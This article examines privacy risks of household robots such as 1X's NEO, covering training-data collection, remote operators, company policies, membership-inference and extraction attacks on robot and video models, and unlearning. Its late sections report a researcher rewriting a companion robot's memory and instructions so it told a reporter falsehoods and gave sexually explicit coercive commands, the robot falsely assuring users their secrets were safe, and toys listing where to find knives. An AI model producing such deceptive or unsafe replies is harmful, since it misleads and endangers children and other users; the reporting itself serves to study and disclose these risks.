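Each example records, moment by moment, the camera images, the instruction (such as "fold the towel") and the movement that the demonstrator made next. During training, the model predicts the movement from the images and the instruction, and the training program adjusts the model to bring its prediction closer to the recorded movement. In the simplest version, training minimizes the squared error ‖π(*o*, *l*) − *a*‖², averaged over all the recorded moments, where *o* is the images, *l* the instruction, *a* the recorded movement and π the model.

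A model trained this way works best in situations that resemble its training examples, and small errors add up. If a chore has 60 steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the chore in only 55% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it completes 94%. The real figures are often worse, because a slip leaves the robot in a position that careful demonstrators never recorded, which makes its next action less reliable. Recordings of people correcting a robot's mistakes are therefore especially useful to its maker.

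Homes supply far more variety than factories, where the same part tends to arrive in the same place. TBPN Digest's *1X Technologies CEO on deploying 100 NEO humanoid robots into homes* (2025) summarises an interview in which 1X's head, Bernt Børnich, argued that a factory yields only about 20 to 30 hours of useful training data before the robot stops learning from it. Homes keep producing new layouts and unpredictable activity. Børnich sells home robots, and the source is a summary, so the exact hours deserve little weight. The general point is more plausible, and it fits Figure's home trials, in which robots did far better after training on recordings of people.

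Robot models need recordings from many homes, but not necessarily from every buyer's. In January 2026, 1X announced a model that learns largely from internet video and then from a smaller amount of robot data. The company showed its robot NEO ironing a shirt and operating a toilet seat, and said the training data contained no examples of these tasks. 1X chose the demonstrations, so they don't establish how often NEO succeeds. But the better this approach works, the less reason companies have to record their customers.

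### Four ways to make a recording

In teleoperation, a person wearing a virtual reality headset controls the robot. Because the robot's own body does the chore, the recording pairs each image with the exact movement of its joints, and the model can learn from it directly. NEO's model, Redwood, learns by repeating tasks that people have performed this way, according to *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Promises Help With Household Chores* (Jungco, 2025). The method is slow, since each hour of recordings takes an hour of an operator's time and requires a robot.

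Filming people is cheaper. Someone wears a camera on the head or chest and films their own cooking and cleaning, usually for pay. *Training Data for 1X Technologies*, a sales pitch from the data seller Claru, lists first-person and third-person video of household chores among 1X's needs, along with thousands of hours of teleoperated demonstrations from varied homes. It doesn't show that 1X bought anything. Figure has been more open about using this method, announcing in September 2025 that it would gather first-person video in homes belonging to Brookfield, a property company with more than 100,000 residential units.

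Video of a person contains no joint commands, so software has to estimate where the hands were in each image and translate their movement for a robot with different fingers and arms. Both steps introduce errors. Sensor gloves and handheld grippers avoid much of this problem because the volunteer does the chore with a device shaped like the robot's hand, and its sensors record position and grip. New York University researchers built a handheld gripper from a cheap grabbing tool and an iPhone for Dobb-E, a project published in 2023. They collected 13 hours of recordings in 22 New York homes, or about 35 minutes per home, and made the data public.

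A camera near the hand mostly films the drawer or cup in front of it, so this method probably captures fewer faces than a head-mounted camera. Sunday, a Californian start-up, relies on gloves to collect training data. When it introduced its home robot Memo in November 2025, it said it had collected recordings from more than 500 homes and had trained its model without any data from robots.

The last source is robots that customers already own, which can send the maker clips of the chores they do. If 10,000 robots each sent one hour of clips a day, the maker would receive more than a year of continuous footage every day without paying anyone to film it.

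| Source | What it captures | Who may see it | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant operator | Live video and sound, and the robot's movements | The operator, then staff who prepare training data | The owner, who then goes without help on that chore |
| Paid filming | Hands, rooms and anyone who walks past | The data firm's staff and the makers that buy the video | The person filming |
| Glove or handheld gripper | A close view of objects, with hand position and grip | The researchers or maker, or anyone if they publish the data | The volunteer |
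| Robot already sold | Whatever the robot senses during chores | Staff and annotators who receive samples | The owner, if the maker offers a choice |

In all four rows, the person who can refuse is the one who signed up. Whether guests and children have any say is a separate problem. Unlike a robot's owner, volunteers and paid filmers decide when recording starts and can tidy the room first. They also have less reason to forget about the camera.

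### Booking a remote operator for NEO

NEO works on its own by default, but 1X employees called Experts can guide it through unfamiliar chores. According to The Jerusalem Post, owners use an app to schedule a session and specify the task. AiNews' *1X’s NEO Home Robot Launches*, written with help from ChatGPT, adds that the owner must actively agree each time an operator connects and can end the session at any moment.

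1X's website describes the Experts as "1X employees physically present in the USA", according to Gizmodo's *Neo Wants to Usher in the Era of 'Robotics Slop'*. That should make them easier to supervise than the contract workers abroad who leaked iRobot's test images, but the man who watched women through their Ring cameras was also an employee.

The light rings around NEO's ears change colour during a session, according to AiNews. 1X's product page, *NEO*, describes the same rings as a display of the robot's general status, such as battery level and attention. The owner may know what each colour means, but a visiting plumber probably won't.

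Owners can limit what the operator sees with no-go zones and blurring, but software has to find a person before it can blur them, and it will sometimes miss someone who is half hidden behind a door or bending over a bath. If it misses one image in a hundred, an hour-long session at 30 images a second with someone always in view would contain 1,080 unblurred images, or 36 seconds of video. Blurring people also leaves voices, family photographs and letters exposed, unless 1X masks those too. It may also interfere with chores that involve a person, such as handing over a cup.

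The descriptions of blurring cover what the operator sees, but not whether 1X also blurs the copy it keeps for training. Blurring that copy matters at least as much, because 1X may keep it for years and more people may view it.

Owners, like employees, can look through a NEO remotely. 1X advertises that they can pilot the robot "from anywhere in the world" with the app and a headset. This is useful for checking whether the stove is off, but it also lets whoever controls the account move its camera around a home while a partner, tenant or babysitter is there. The approval step for Experts doesn't protect those people from the owner.

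### What 1X keeps

The clearest statement about training comes from 1X's FAQ. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it uses data from real-world tasks to improve NEO's capabilities and safety, that it does not sell the data or use it to profile customers, and that customers "can always opt out". Jungco adds that 1X encrypts customer data, restricts access to it and lets users review in the app what they share.

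Accounts of what 1X stores seem to conflict. AiNews reports that NEO sends only limited sensor data to the company's servers to fulfil a specific request, and that this data "isn't stored". Gizmodo describes video going back to 1X for training. Both could be right if AiNews means something like a spoken question that the robot passes to a server, and Gizmodo means recordings of chores. AiNews also claims that the robot stores no personal data at all. That is hard to reconcile with *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), which advertises a memory feature that recalls past conversations, birthdays and grocery lists. Perhaps those memories stay on the robot, in which case a thief or a later owner could be a bigger risk than 1X.

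1X's formal documents are less informative than its publicity. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025) is dated 27 October, the day before NEO went on sale. The policy covers contact details, payments, cookies and job applications, but not NEO's cameras, remote operators or model training. In it, 1X says it does not knowingly collect children's data through its website. A robot in a family home can't avoid recording children, which suggests that 1X wrote the policy for the website alone.

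Even so, 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) required everyone who paid the $200 deposit to confirm that they had read this policy and consented to it. These customers reserved a NEO based on a web page and some interviews, and they will see the Terms of Sale only when 1X invites them to complete the purchase. They then have 14 days to cancel for a full refund, which gives them time to read the terms before paying the other $19,800.

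1X's policy also allows it to transfer or sell customers' information in a merger or bankruptcy. The clause applies only to data covered by that policy, so we can't tell from it what will happen to robot recordings. Given iRobot's sale, customers have reason to check the Terms of Sale for the same clause.

### Whether NEO has reached customers

1X aimed to launch NEO in homes by the end of 2025, a year before its current deadline, according to TBPN Digest. Under the pre-order terms, each of the 10,000 launch orders is only a place on a waiting list with a refundable deposit. If all 10,000 customers paid the standard $200 deposit, 1X took in about $2 million, compared with $200 million if they all buy a robot at full price.

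The evidence on whether 1X has delivered its NEO robot to consumers is mixed. Contrary Research's *1X*, an investor profile that was online in August 2026, says the company had started "initial consumer deployments". But on 3 November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO an upcoming robot that its maker had promised to deliver that year. These accounts may differ because the early deployments went to selected customers under confidentiality agreements, a plan TBPN Digest mentioned in 2025. A household bound by such an agreement couldn't easily tell the public what the robot had recorded.

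Much of the experience of living with NEO therefore comes from employees and their families. Koetsier describes staff who took home robot heads with factory defects and used them, without bodies, to control their televisions and other devices. Each head still has cameras, microphones and an internet connection. Staff understand the technology better than most customers will, but they may find it harder to refuse a test or complain about one.

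### Other makers' terms

According to AiNews, neither Figure nor Tesla had published a data policy specific to its humanoid by October 2025, although Tesla has a general company policy. Figure has since tested its robots in homes, so its terms for those homes matter more now. BGR notes that Unitree, like 1X, has told customers that most tasks will need teleoperation so that the robots can learn.

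AGIBOT's *AimMaster Privacy Policy* (8 May 2026) is closer to what household robots need, because the Chinese humanoid maker wrote it for its remote-operation platforms and apps. It names the company responsible for personal data in each market, such as a Singapore subsidiary for Singapore and a Japanese one for Japan and Korea, so users have someone to complain to. However, the policy is addressed to the platforms' users, who may not be the people in front of the robot.

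Boston Dynamics, which makes robots for industry, states in its *Privacy Policy* that it collects information from the products it sells or leases "with your consent". 1X's policy had no such line in October 2025. Few people change a default, as Ring found when it made two-factor login optional. If the same is true of robots, a maker that records unless owners object will get footage from nearly every home, while one that asks first will get much less.

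Sunday's approach avoids that choice, at least at the start, because a maker that trains its first model on recordings from paid volunteers doesn't have to ask buyers for them. It may still want recordings from customers' robots later, to learn about failures that didn't occur in the volunteers' recordings.

### The bargain and its critics

Børnich has defended collecting data as part of a "social contract" that buyers accept. In Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, he describes privacy as a sliding scale, where NEO works better the more data its owner gives up.

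Safety is another argument for recording in real homes. A robot may respond badly to a toddler crawling behind it, or a pan handle sticking out over the edge of the stove, if it was never trained on such situations, and staged recordings may leave out hazards that nobody anticipated. This argument is stronger for recordings of near misses than for recordings of routine tasks such as folding towels.

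Makers also have a financial reason to collect data. If an owner booked an hour of remote help every day and the operator earned $20 an hour, the wages alone would come to about $600 a month, more than the $499 subscription. Ten thousand such owners would keep 1,250 operators busy for eight hours a day. The maker would have to teach its robots to do the chores or ration the help. The Robot Report has suggested that 1X could instead accept teleoperation as the product and sell remote housekeeping. That would reduce the need for training data, but people would keep watching through the cameras indefinitely.

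Critics object first to having someone watching inside the home. Gizmodo described the offer as paying $20,000 to let a stranger in. It relied on a Wall Street Journal review in which a person controlled NEO throughout, but the robot still took two minutes to fold one shirt and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. NEO may have improved since that October 2025 review, but *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) reports, citing a WIRED interview, that engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of the movements in a 2026 demonstration of NEO's hands.

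Børnich has called NEO safer than hiring a house cleaner. Gizmodo replied that a household can check a cleaner's references, and that cleaners don't wear cameras. A company can log every movement an operator makes, which nobody does with a cleaner, but the robot's recordings can be copied, unlike a cleaner's memories. The Robot Report has argued that 1X should protect operators' anonymity. That is reasonable because customers might harass them, but it would prevent owners from checking their references.

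Ynet News' *NEO* raises questions about the pay and conditions of operators, who may be training the machines that will replace them. Operators could also witness violence or a medical emergency in a home and have only the robot's arms to help with.

A more difficult objection is that agreement isn't really optional. In principle, an owner can opt out of training and never book an Expert. But Børnich expected operators to do most of the work at first, so an owner who refuses their help would have a $20,000 robot that can do only basic chores. An owner who opts out only of training gives up less, because the operator can still do the laundry. Agreement will be much freer than critics fear if 1X keeps these two choices separate in its final terms, but buyers will have little choice if they must let 1X use the recording to get an Expert's help.

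A TechRadar poll of its WhatsApp followers found mixed views on a robot learning from data in their homes. Of 870 respondents, 48 (about 6%) were happy with it and 340 (39%) called it awful and a total breach of privacy. The largest group, 409 people (47%), were unsure but thought a housekeeping robot would be "awesome". Respondents were volunteers from one site's audience, and many may have been reacting to the price or the remote operator rather than to the use of their data.

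People who don't want their data used for training also have to refuse before it happens. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer, told TechRadar that training a model on someone's data is "virtually impossible to completely unwind".

### Which promises an outsider could check

| Promise about NEO | What an owner or outside tester can check | What only 1X's systems or records would show |
|---|---|---|
| An Expert connects only with approval | Whether the app asks each time | Whether staff have any way round the approval |
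| The ear lights show a remote session | Whether they change during a booked session | Whether software could switch the signal off |
| People and rooms are masked | Whether the robot stays out of a blocked room | What the operator sees, and whether the stored copy is masked |
| Operators are employees in the USA | Very little | Staff and login records |
| Owners can opt out of training | Whether the robot sends much less data afterwards | What happens to recordings it has already sent |
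| 1X does not sell data or build profiles | Very little | Contracts and databases |

Owners who measure NEO's Wi-Fi traffic can't prove that the opt-out has stopped the robot from sending data, because it also has its own 5G connection. A laboratory could put the robot in a room that blocks mobile signals and compare its Wi-Fi traffic before and after the opt-out.

The app's list of shared data can help owners spot recordings they didn't expect, but not recordings the list leaves out. Finding those would require 1X to let an independent auditor compare the list with the files on its servers. Børnich has acknowledged that a security breach is always possible, according to The Jerusalem Post, so the auditor would also need to check how much footage 1X keeps and for how long. The company's 2025 policy sets no fixed retention period even for the website data it covers, and lists "business interest"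 among the reasons for keeping that data.

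## Can a trained model give away what it learned in a home?

Even if a robot maker deletes a customer's recordings on request, the models it trained on them remain. Suppose a family lets the maker train a model on a clip of their robot loading the dishwasher. The clip also shows a calendar on the fridge that lists hospital appointments. The family later changes its mind and the maker deletes the clip, but the model is already running in thousands of other homes.

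The risk depends on whether the model stored anything specific to that kitchen, whether an outsider can tell that the company trained on the family's clip, and whether an outsider can recover details of the kitchen or the calendar appointments from the model. Researchers have shown that outsiders can sometimes tell whether particular data was used to train a robot model. There is much less evidence that anyone could recover the appointments.

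### Storing, detecting and recovering

Memorisation means that a model keeps information about a particular training example, beyond the general pattern that many examples share. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes it in language models as an unusually high probability for a passage from the training data. A robot can learn the general pattern of opening dishwashers, but if it also tugs twice at the point where one family's door sticks, it has memorised something about that family's kitchen.

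Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether its training included particular data. A former partner with a copy of the dishwasher clip might test the model and conclude that the family took part. The partner already has the clip, so the test would reveal only whether the training data included it.

Training-data extraction means getting the model to reproduce a training example or a fact from it, such as an image of the kitchen or the date of an appointment.

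A model can reveal that a text was in its training data without revealing the text itself. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 language models to run one of the strongest known membership tests. Of the 1,000 texts the test flagged most confidently in one model, 713 were training texts. The researchers could not extract any of them with meaningful probability, and even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

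An output that looks copied from training data can also be a coincidence. If an image model draws white cupboards and a fridge with a calendar on it, many families will recognise their own kitchen. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare a model's output on training data with its output on similar material it never saw. One of their models completed ten-token passages (a token is a word or part of one) from unseen Wikipedia articles about 24% as often as passages from its training data. The equivalent test for a home needs images of similar kitchens that the company never filmed, which an outsider may not have.

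### Tests on robot and video models

*Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the first systematic membership tests on VLAs. The researchers further trained two models, OpenVLA and π0-fast, on half of the demonstrations in each of four parts of LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated chores. They then tried to tell those demonstrations from the ones they had held back.

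The simplest test measures the gap between the model's predicted movement, π(*o*, *l*), and the recorded one, *a*. Imitation learning tries to reduce this gap, so it tends to be smaller for moments the model has already seen. The tester calculates −‖π(*o*, *l*) − *a*‖ and flags any moment that scores above a threshold. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of unseen moments by mistake, the test identified an average of 58% of OpenVLA's training moments and 29% of π0-fast's. A tester who could also read π0-fast's internal probabilities identified 95%.

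The simpler test is called "black-box" because all it needs from the model is its movements, but the tester also needs the recording itself, including the images, the instruction and the movement. A related test did little better than guessing when a generic question replaced the original instruction. Someone who only suspects that a family took part can't run these tests, but the maker, a contractor, the family itself or a thief with the recordings might be able to.

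Another test measured only how smoothly the model moved over a whole demonstration, so it didn't need the recorded movement. It identified 97% of the training demonstrations for OpenVLA but about 2% for π0-fast. The paper reports these figures at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, but each test used only 100 unseen demonstrations and produced no false alarms, so the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

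The training conditions also helped the testers. For one part of LIBERO, the researchers trained OpenVLA for 25,000 steps on 128 moments at a time, or 3.2 million moments in total. These came from 216 demonstrations, so the model saw the same moments many times. AUC, a common score for such tests, is the chance that a training example scores higher than an unseen one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). It rose from 0.50 to 0.80 after 1,000 steps and 0.91 after 3,000. The robot's success rate also rose, from 60% at 1,000 steps to about 70% later, so stopping early would have left the robot somewhat less skilled.

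Peng and colleagues also tried five defences. Adding noise to the movements or rounding them hid the training data better but made the robot much worse at its tasks. The best compromise, randomly switching off parts of the model as it ran, cut the AUC to 0.72 and left the robot with a success rate of 67%. They did not try differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one household can affect the model.

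These rates are probably too high for a model trained on a whole fleet. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that scores above 90% on the LIBERO benchmark largely reflect rote memorisation, so the benchmark may reward the same memorisation that the tests detect. Hayes and colleagues found that the AUC stayed below 0.7 for language models trained once on each text, with the recommended amount of text for their size. One model reached 0.753 after a single pass through a smaller set of texts, and ten passes through the full set raised its AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. A robot model trained briefly on each of 10,000 varied homes should leak less than Peng and colleagues found, but one trained repeatedly on a single family's chores could leak as much.

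Robot models can memorise movements. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model that turns random noise into a movement step by step. They used 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different place. When they put the cup between two of those places, the arm repeated one of the training movements almost exactly instead of blending them. It did this even when shown pictures of a cat or a dog. The researchers expect this to happen less with much larger datasets. A replayed movement might reveal the height of somebody's shelf, but probably not whose shelf it is.

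A robot adapted to one person can reveal more. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on robots that run on large general-purpose models, describes research showing that anyone with access to an adapted robot's model can run it and infer the user's preferences from what it does. This needs no statistical test, so it could affect somebody who sells a robot without erasing what it has learned. One proposed fix makes the robot fall back on its general behaviour unless the user supplies a key.

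World models, which predict what a robot's cameras will see next, could be more revealing because they produce images. Gong and colleagues consider their security and privacy largely unexplored. The closest evidence comes from models that make video from text. *VidLeaks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outsider could tell which videos three of these models, AnimateDiff, Mira and InstructVideo, had been trained on. In the most restricted test, the outsider had only the video in question and could request new videos from the model. With 1% of other videos wrongly flagged as training videos, this test correctly identified 13% of the training videos for AnimateDiff, 5% for Mira and 62% for InstructVideo.

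I would discount the highest figure, because the unseen videos came from a different collection.

AnimateDiff and InstructVideo were trained on videos from WebVid-10M, and *VMDT* (2025) points out that every video in that dataset carries a watermark. The test may therefore have partly detected the dataset rather than the individual video. The result was weakest for Mira, which was trained on a different dataset.

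### What a flag is worth

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 households are in a training set, and a test for membership flags 10% of those households and 0.1% of the rest. It flags 100 households correctly and 99 wrongly, so a flag is right about half the time.

That is too weak to prove anything about one family, but it is far above the 1% chance that each household started with. It could matter a great deal to someone with something to hide. If the company had collected all its recordings in the homes of people with dementia, a flag would suggest a diagnosis. A fraudster deciding whom to phone would find a list with half the names right far more useful than a phone book, and would also call the 99 families listed by mistake.

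A flag also means more to someone who already has a reason to suspect that a family took part. If a former partner thinks there is a 50% chance that the family took part, a flag from the same test raises that chance to 99%. The absence of a flag is only weak evidence that the family did not take part, since the test misses 900 of the 1,000 members.

The table applies the measured rates to the same 100,000 households, assuming one tested clip or moment from each.

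| Test | What the tester needs | Members caught | Others wrongly flagged | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, OpenVLA | The recording and the model's movements | 58% | 0.1% | 85% |
| Peng and colleagues, π0-fast | The recording and the model's movements | 29% | 0.1% | 74% |
| Peng and colleagues, π0-fast | The recording and the model's internal probabilities | 95% | 0.1% | 91% |
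| Wang and colleagues, InstructVideo | The video and permission to use the model | 62% | 1% | 39% |
| Wang and colleagues, AnimateDiff | The video and permission to use the model | 13% | 1% | 11% |
| Wang and colleagues, Mira | The video and permission to use the model | 5% | 1% | 5% |

The false alarm rate matters most when few of the households tested were in the training data. Several clips from the same home would give a tester more evidence. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC above 0.8 on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, using sets of only five samples.

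### Could anyone get the picture back?

A VLA outputs movements, so an attacker can't simply ask it for a picture of the kitchen. But makers usually build VLAs on models that understand images and text, and researchers have reconstructed training images from such models. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025) reports a reconstruction accuracy of 61.21% under human evaluation. The method uses the model's internal calculations, so an attacker would need the model file. If a robot runs the model on board, that file may be stored in the buyer's home. It is not yet known whether the method would still work after a maker has retrained the model to control a robot.

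Image generators have copied training pictures more directly, especially pictures that appeared many times. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) describes a test of Stable Diffusion 2 with 197 prompts linked to heavily duplicated pictures, mostly a flooring company's product photographs. Of 1,576 generated images, 1,184 closely resembled a training picture, but only 40 resembled the one linked to their prompt. The model had apparently learned the company's standard layout rather than any single photograph.

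Video models seem to copy their training data less than image models do. *VMDT* found a similarity of about 0.24 between generated videos and training clips, compared with about 0.7 for image models, and no sign of verbatim copying. However, *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024) shows training clips extracted from a video model trained on UCF-101, a fairly small set of clips of people doing everyday activities.

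Home recordings favour memorisation partly because a robot films the same living room every day, repeating it much as the flooring photographs were repeated. According to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), rare or unique material also increases memorisation in language models. If both effects carry over to robots, the most exposed home would be one with an unusual feature that appears in hundreds of clips, such as a stairlift. The hospital appointment is probably safer, because it is small, hard to read and soon out of date.

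A household's routine may be easier to recover than its appearance. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) tested models that predict where people will go next, and found that attackers could more easily reconstruct unseen parts of a person's movements when the model had memorised that person. A robot that learns when each room is empty has similar data, though the study did not include robots.

Keeping recordings at home doesn't fully protect privacy. In some proposed schemes, each robot trains its own copy of the model and sends the maker only the resulting updates. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that someone who can see a stream of such updates can reconstruct what an AI agent saw and did in test environments, including scenes unlike those the attack had learned from. An outsider with only the finished model could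 not carry out this attack, because it requires the updates.

### Deleting a home from a model

The easiest step for a company is to remove the clip from its training set. Models it later trains from scratch won't learn from the clip. But removing it doesn't change the robots already in use, and if the company builds its next model on top of the current one, some of the clip's influence may carry over.

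Retraining without the clip removes its influence completely. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) calls this often impractical because repeating it for every request takes so much computing. But the amount of computing depends on the stage of training in which the clip was used. Peng and colleagues needed about 17 to 28 hours on four graphics processors to adapt OpenVLA to half of one part of LIBERO. A company that used home recordings only for this kind of adaptation could gather a month's deletion requests and repeat the run without those homes. The privacy lawyer Kathleen McGee's phrase, "virtually impossible to completely unwind", is therefore too strong for such recordings, though it is closer to the truth for those used in the original training, which for OpenVLA included 970,000 demonstrations.

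Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the model from scratch. In a simple version, the company continues training but minimises *L*(keep) − λ*L*(forget), where *L* is the model's error on each group of examples and λ sets how much weight forgetting gets. The model gets worse at the examples it should forget and stays good at the rest. *VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) adapts this idea to VLAs. It edits the part that processes images, then the part that connects images to language, and then the part that chooses movements, because editing only one of these worked less well.

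On OpenVLA, with demonstrations from real robots, the new method scored 93 for forgetting, and the model still succeeded at 78% of tasks. Simply increasing the model's error also scored 93 but cut success to 40%. Compressing the model, as a maker might do to fit it on a robot's computer, lowered the new method's forgetting score to 88 and a rival method's from 89 to 78.

Ranjan and Polyzou say that their method gives no formal guarantee of erasure, and they leave open whether it removes knowledge or mostly stops the model from expressing it. They tested the removal of unwanted behaviours rather than one family's recordings, and none of their six measures was a membership test. The results therefore don't show whether a former partner who has the dishwasher clip could still detect that the model was trained on it.

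*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that further training on harmless data can also bring back content that a model had supposedly forgotten. *EvoMU* (2026) cites work suggesting that unlearning can be more like hiding information than deleting it. If robot models behave the same way, a routine update could restore what the company had promised to remove.

In tests on image and language models, *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) also found that examples resembling a deleted one can preserve its influence. Deleting one clip of a kitchen may achieve little if the company keeps 300 others of the same room, so a family's request would have to cover all of them. If the remaining influence comes from a neighbour's identical kitchen, it is less worrying, because the model would have learned that layout without the family's recordings.

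A family that kept a copy of its recording could in principle use a membership test to check whether the company had complied with a deletion request. A positive result might expose a company that ignored the request, though one such result is weak evidence. A negative result can't confirm deletion because, as Cooper and colleagues stress, failing to detect memorisation is not evidence against it. The family would also need access to the model, which the maker controls. Deleting the whole model, as regulators sometimes order, avoids these doubts but takes the model away from every customer.

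### Stealing the recordings instead

For nearly every household, theft of the raw recordings is the bigger risk. A thief who copies the dishwasher clip can see the kitchen, the calendar and everyone in the room without any statistical analysis. The South Korean camera intruders needed only to exploit weak passwords to get videos, which they sold for an average of about $30 each. The best membership tests on robots mostly help someone who already has the recording, and researchers have not yet shown that they can recover a real home from a household robot's model. A maker with a limited budget would probably protect its customers better by deleting raw footage early than by perfecting unlearning.

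The model becomes the greater concern once the recordings are gone. A company can delete footage from its servers, but copies of the model are stored on every robot in the fleet, including those that owners have sold or taken offline. If the maker publishes the model, as OpenVLA's developers did, anyone can keep a copy indefinitely and try new attacks on it as they are developed. Retraining without a family's clip doesn't change existing copies, and the corrected model can reach only robots that still receive updates.

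## What new risks come when an AI model runs the robot?

A robot that runs on a language model can interpret the data it collects, whereas someone who steals a vacuum's floor plans or camera images has to work out what they mean. The robot can summarise what people tell it, keep the summaries for months and answer questions about them. It also takes instructions in ordinary speech or writing, so anyone nearby can give it instructions, and it has to decide what to repeat and to whom.

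### From talk to profile

In October 2026 The Verge published an investigation of Eiliko, a small robot that chats with children and adults. It drew on the work of Sammy Azdoufal, a researcher who had gained access to thousands of DJI vacuums earlier that year. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that he could access 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active Eiliko. The largest share came from the United States, and more than 31,000 of the user profiles belonged to children.

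That is about 190 conversations per robot. Energize Lab's service had already analysed them and recorded each user's name, age, birthday, occupation, relationships and personality traits. Azdoufal said the company stored these profiles alongside email and internet addresses and a searchable database of the conversations. The number of conversations might once have given the owners some protection, because someone reading one a minute would need more than a hundred working years to get through them all.

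One profile described a 52-year-old customer service worker as kind and hardworking, and added that she "has difficulty trusting family members" and "currently feels isolated". These details would be very useful to a fraudster looking for a victim. When Azdoufal searched the database for "suicide", he got passages in which users had asked about death.

The Verge also checked whether a new owner would be exposed. A reporter bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes the next day, and within minutes Azdoufal had the complete transcript. LiFO's *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών είχε 13 εκατομμύρια συνομιλίες* (2026) names the reporter as Sean Hollister, who had asked the robot whether it ever told anyone else what he said. It replied, "Your secrets are safe with me." The model probably had no information about the company's servers and produced what a friendly character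 would say, but a child can't tell that kind of reply from a fact about data storage.

The service also kept photographs of children and short audio recordings at web addresses that anyone could open. One recording had a baby crying in the background. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposure.

Bondu, which makes an AI plush toy, had a similar failure. Anyone with a Gmail account could read about 50,000 chats between children and their toys, according to Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026). Bondu had advertised 18 months of testing for its safety and behaviour systems, but such systems control what a toy says to a child and don't restrict who can read the chats.

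Building a profile of this kind takes little effort. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test of household robots in simulated homes, used one model to read past conversations and record lasting facts, such as preferences, schedules and promises the robot had made. The robot could then look up ten entries at a time, half of them the closest matches to its query and the rest weighted towards the most recent day.

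Such a lookup usually matches by meaning. Software turns each memory into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings point in similar directions. It then compares the question *q* with each memory *m* using (*q* · *m*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*m*‖), which is close to 1 when the two are alike. A search for "depression" can find "I can't face Monday", although the word never appears.

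People have good reasons to want a robot that remembers, since one that cooks for them needs to recall a nut allergy from one day to the next. But *Not Forgotten* (2026), which describes a similar memory for a humanoid robot head, notes that researchers have concentrated on building such memories rather than on how people experience them.

Users rarely choose what an AI system stores in its memory. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and 35% of the users had entries that included health information. These users had typed the information to a chatbot themselves, whereas a robot in the kitchen also picks up conversations between other people.

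The profiles can also be wrong. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys*, which tested Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, found that the "insights" some toys offer parents about their children were unreliable. A child who keeps asking about dinosaurs may love them, or may have learned that the toy answers those questions well. An inaccurate note about someone's loneliness or honesty could do as much damage as an accurate one if an insurer or an estranged relative believed it.

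### Rewriting what the robot says

Azdoufal could change Hollister's robot as well as read from it. After he remotely altered its memory and the way its language model responded, the robot addressed Hollister as Martha, told him his parents had died in a car accident and said that the Earth was flat. When Hollister objected that a teacher had taught him otherwise, the robot replied that the teacher was wrong and that it had verified the claim itself.

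Some of the robot's safeguards worked. For example, it warned against getting into a stranger's car. Asked whether vaccines cause autism, it said, "I am still learning about that topic." TechSpot counts this as a safeguard that worked, but while the robot avoided spreading a falsehood, it didn't say that vaccines do not cause autism. In a later test, the robot gave sexually explicit, coercive commands.

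Before each reply, a chatbot's software usually sends the model a written brief containing the character's instructions, some stored memories and the latest message. Anyone who can edit the brief can change the character without changing the model. The warning about the stranger's car may have come from the model's own training, which would explain why it survived. A parent who tested the toy with only that question would have concluded that the toy was safe.

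Azdoufal said an attacker could make such changes across the whole fleet at once, though he demonstrated them on one robot, with the reporter's cooperation. The same sort of server fault let strangers take over robot vacuums. The men who shouted through Ring cameras and Ecovacs vacuums were obviously intruders, but an altered companion is harder to notice because it speaks in its usual voice and may know the child's name and birthday.

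Children are likely to believe what the robot tells them. Fairplay's *AI Toys Advisory* (2025), from a group that campaigns against marketing to children, cites research in which 75% of children aged 3 to 10 believed that Amazon's Alexa always tells the truth.

Toys can also behave unsafely when no intruder is involved. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny and the GoLabs AI Panda, discussed sex explicitly and suggested where in the house to look for hazardous objects. The Panda listed ten places to look for knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a quick check in the shop would have missed the problem.

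Common Sense Media judged 27% of outputs from the three toys it tested unsuitable for children, including content about self-harm and drugs. The share depends on what the testers asked and is probably lower in ordinary play. Parents can't rely on the app to catch such content, because the testers found that alerts about risky content arrived late and that transcripts left out words without explanation.

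### Instructions hidden in what a robot sees, hears or reads

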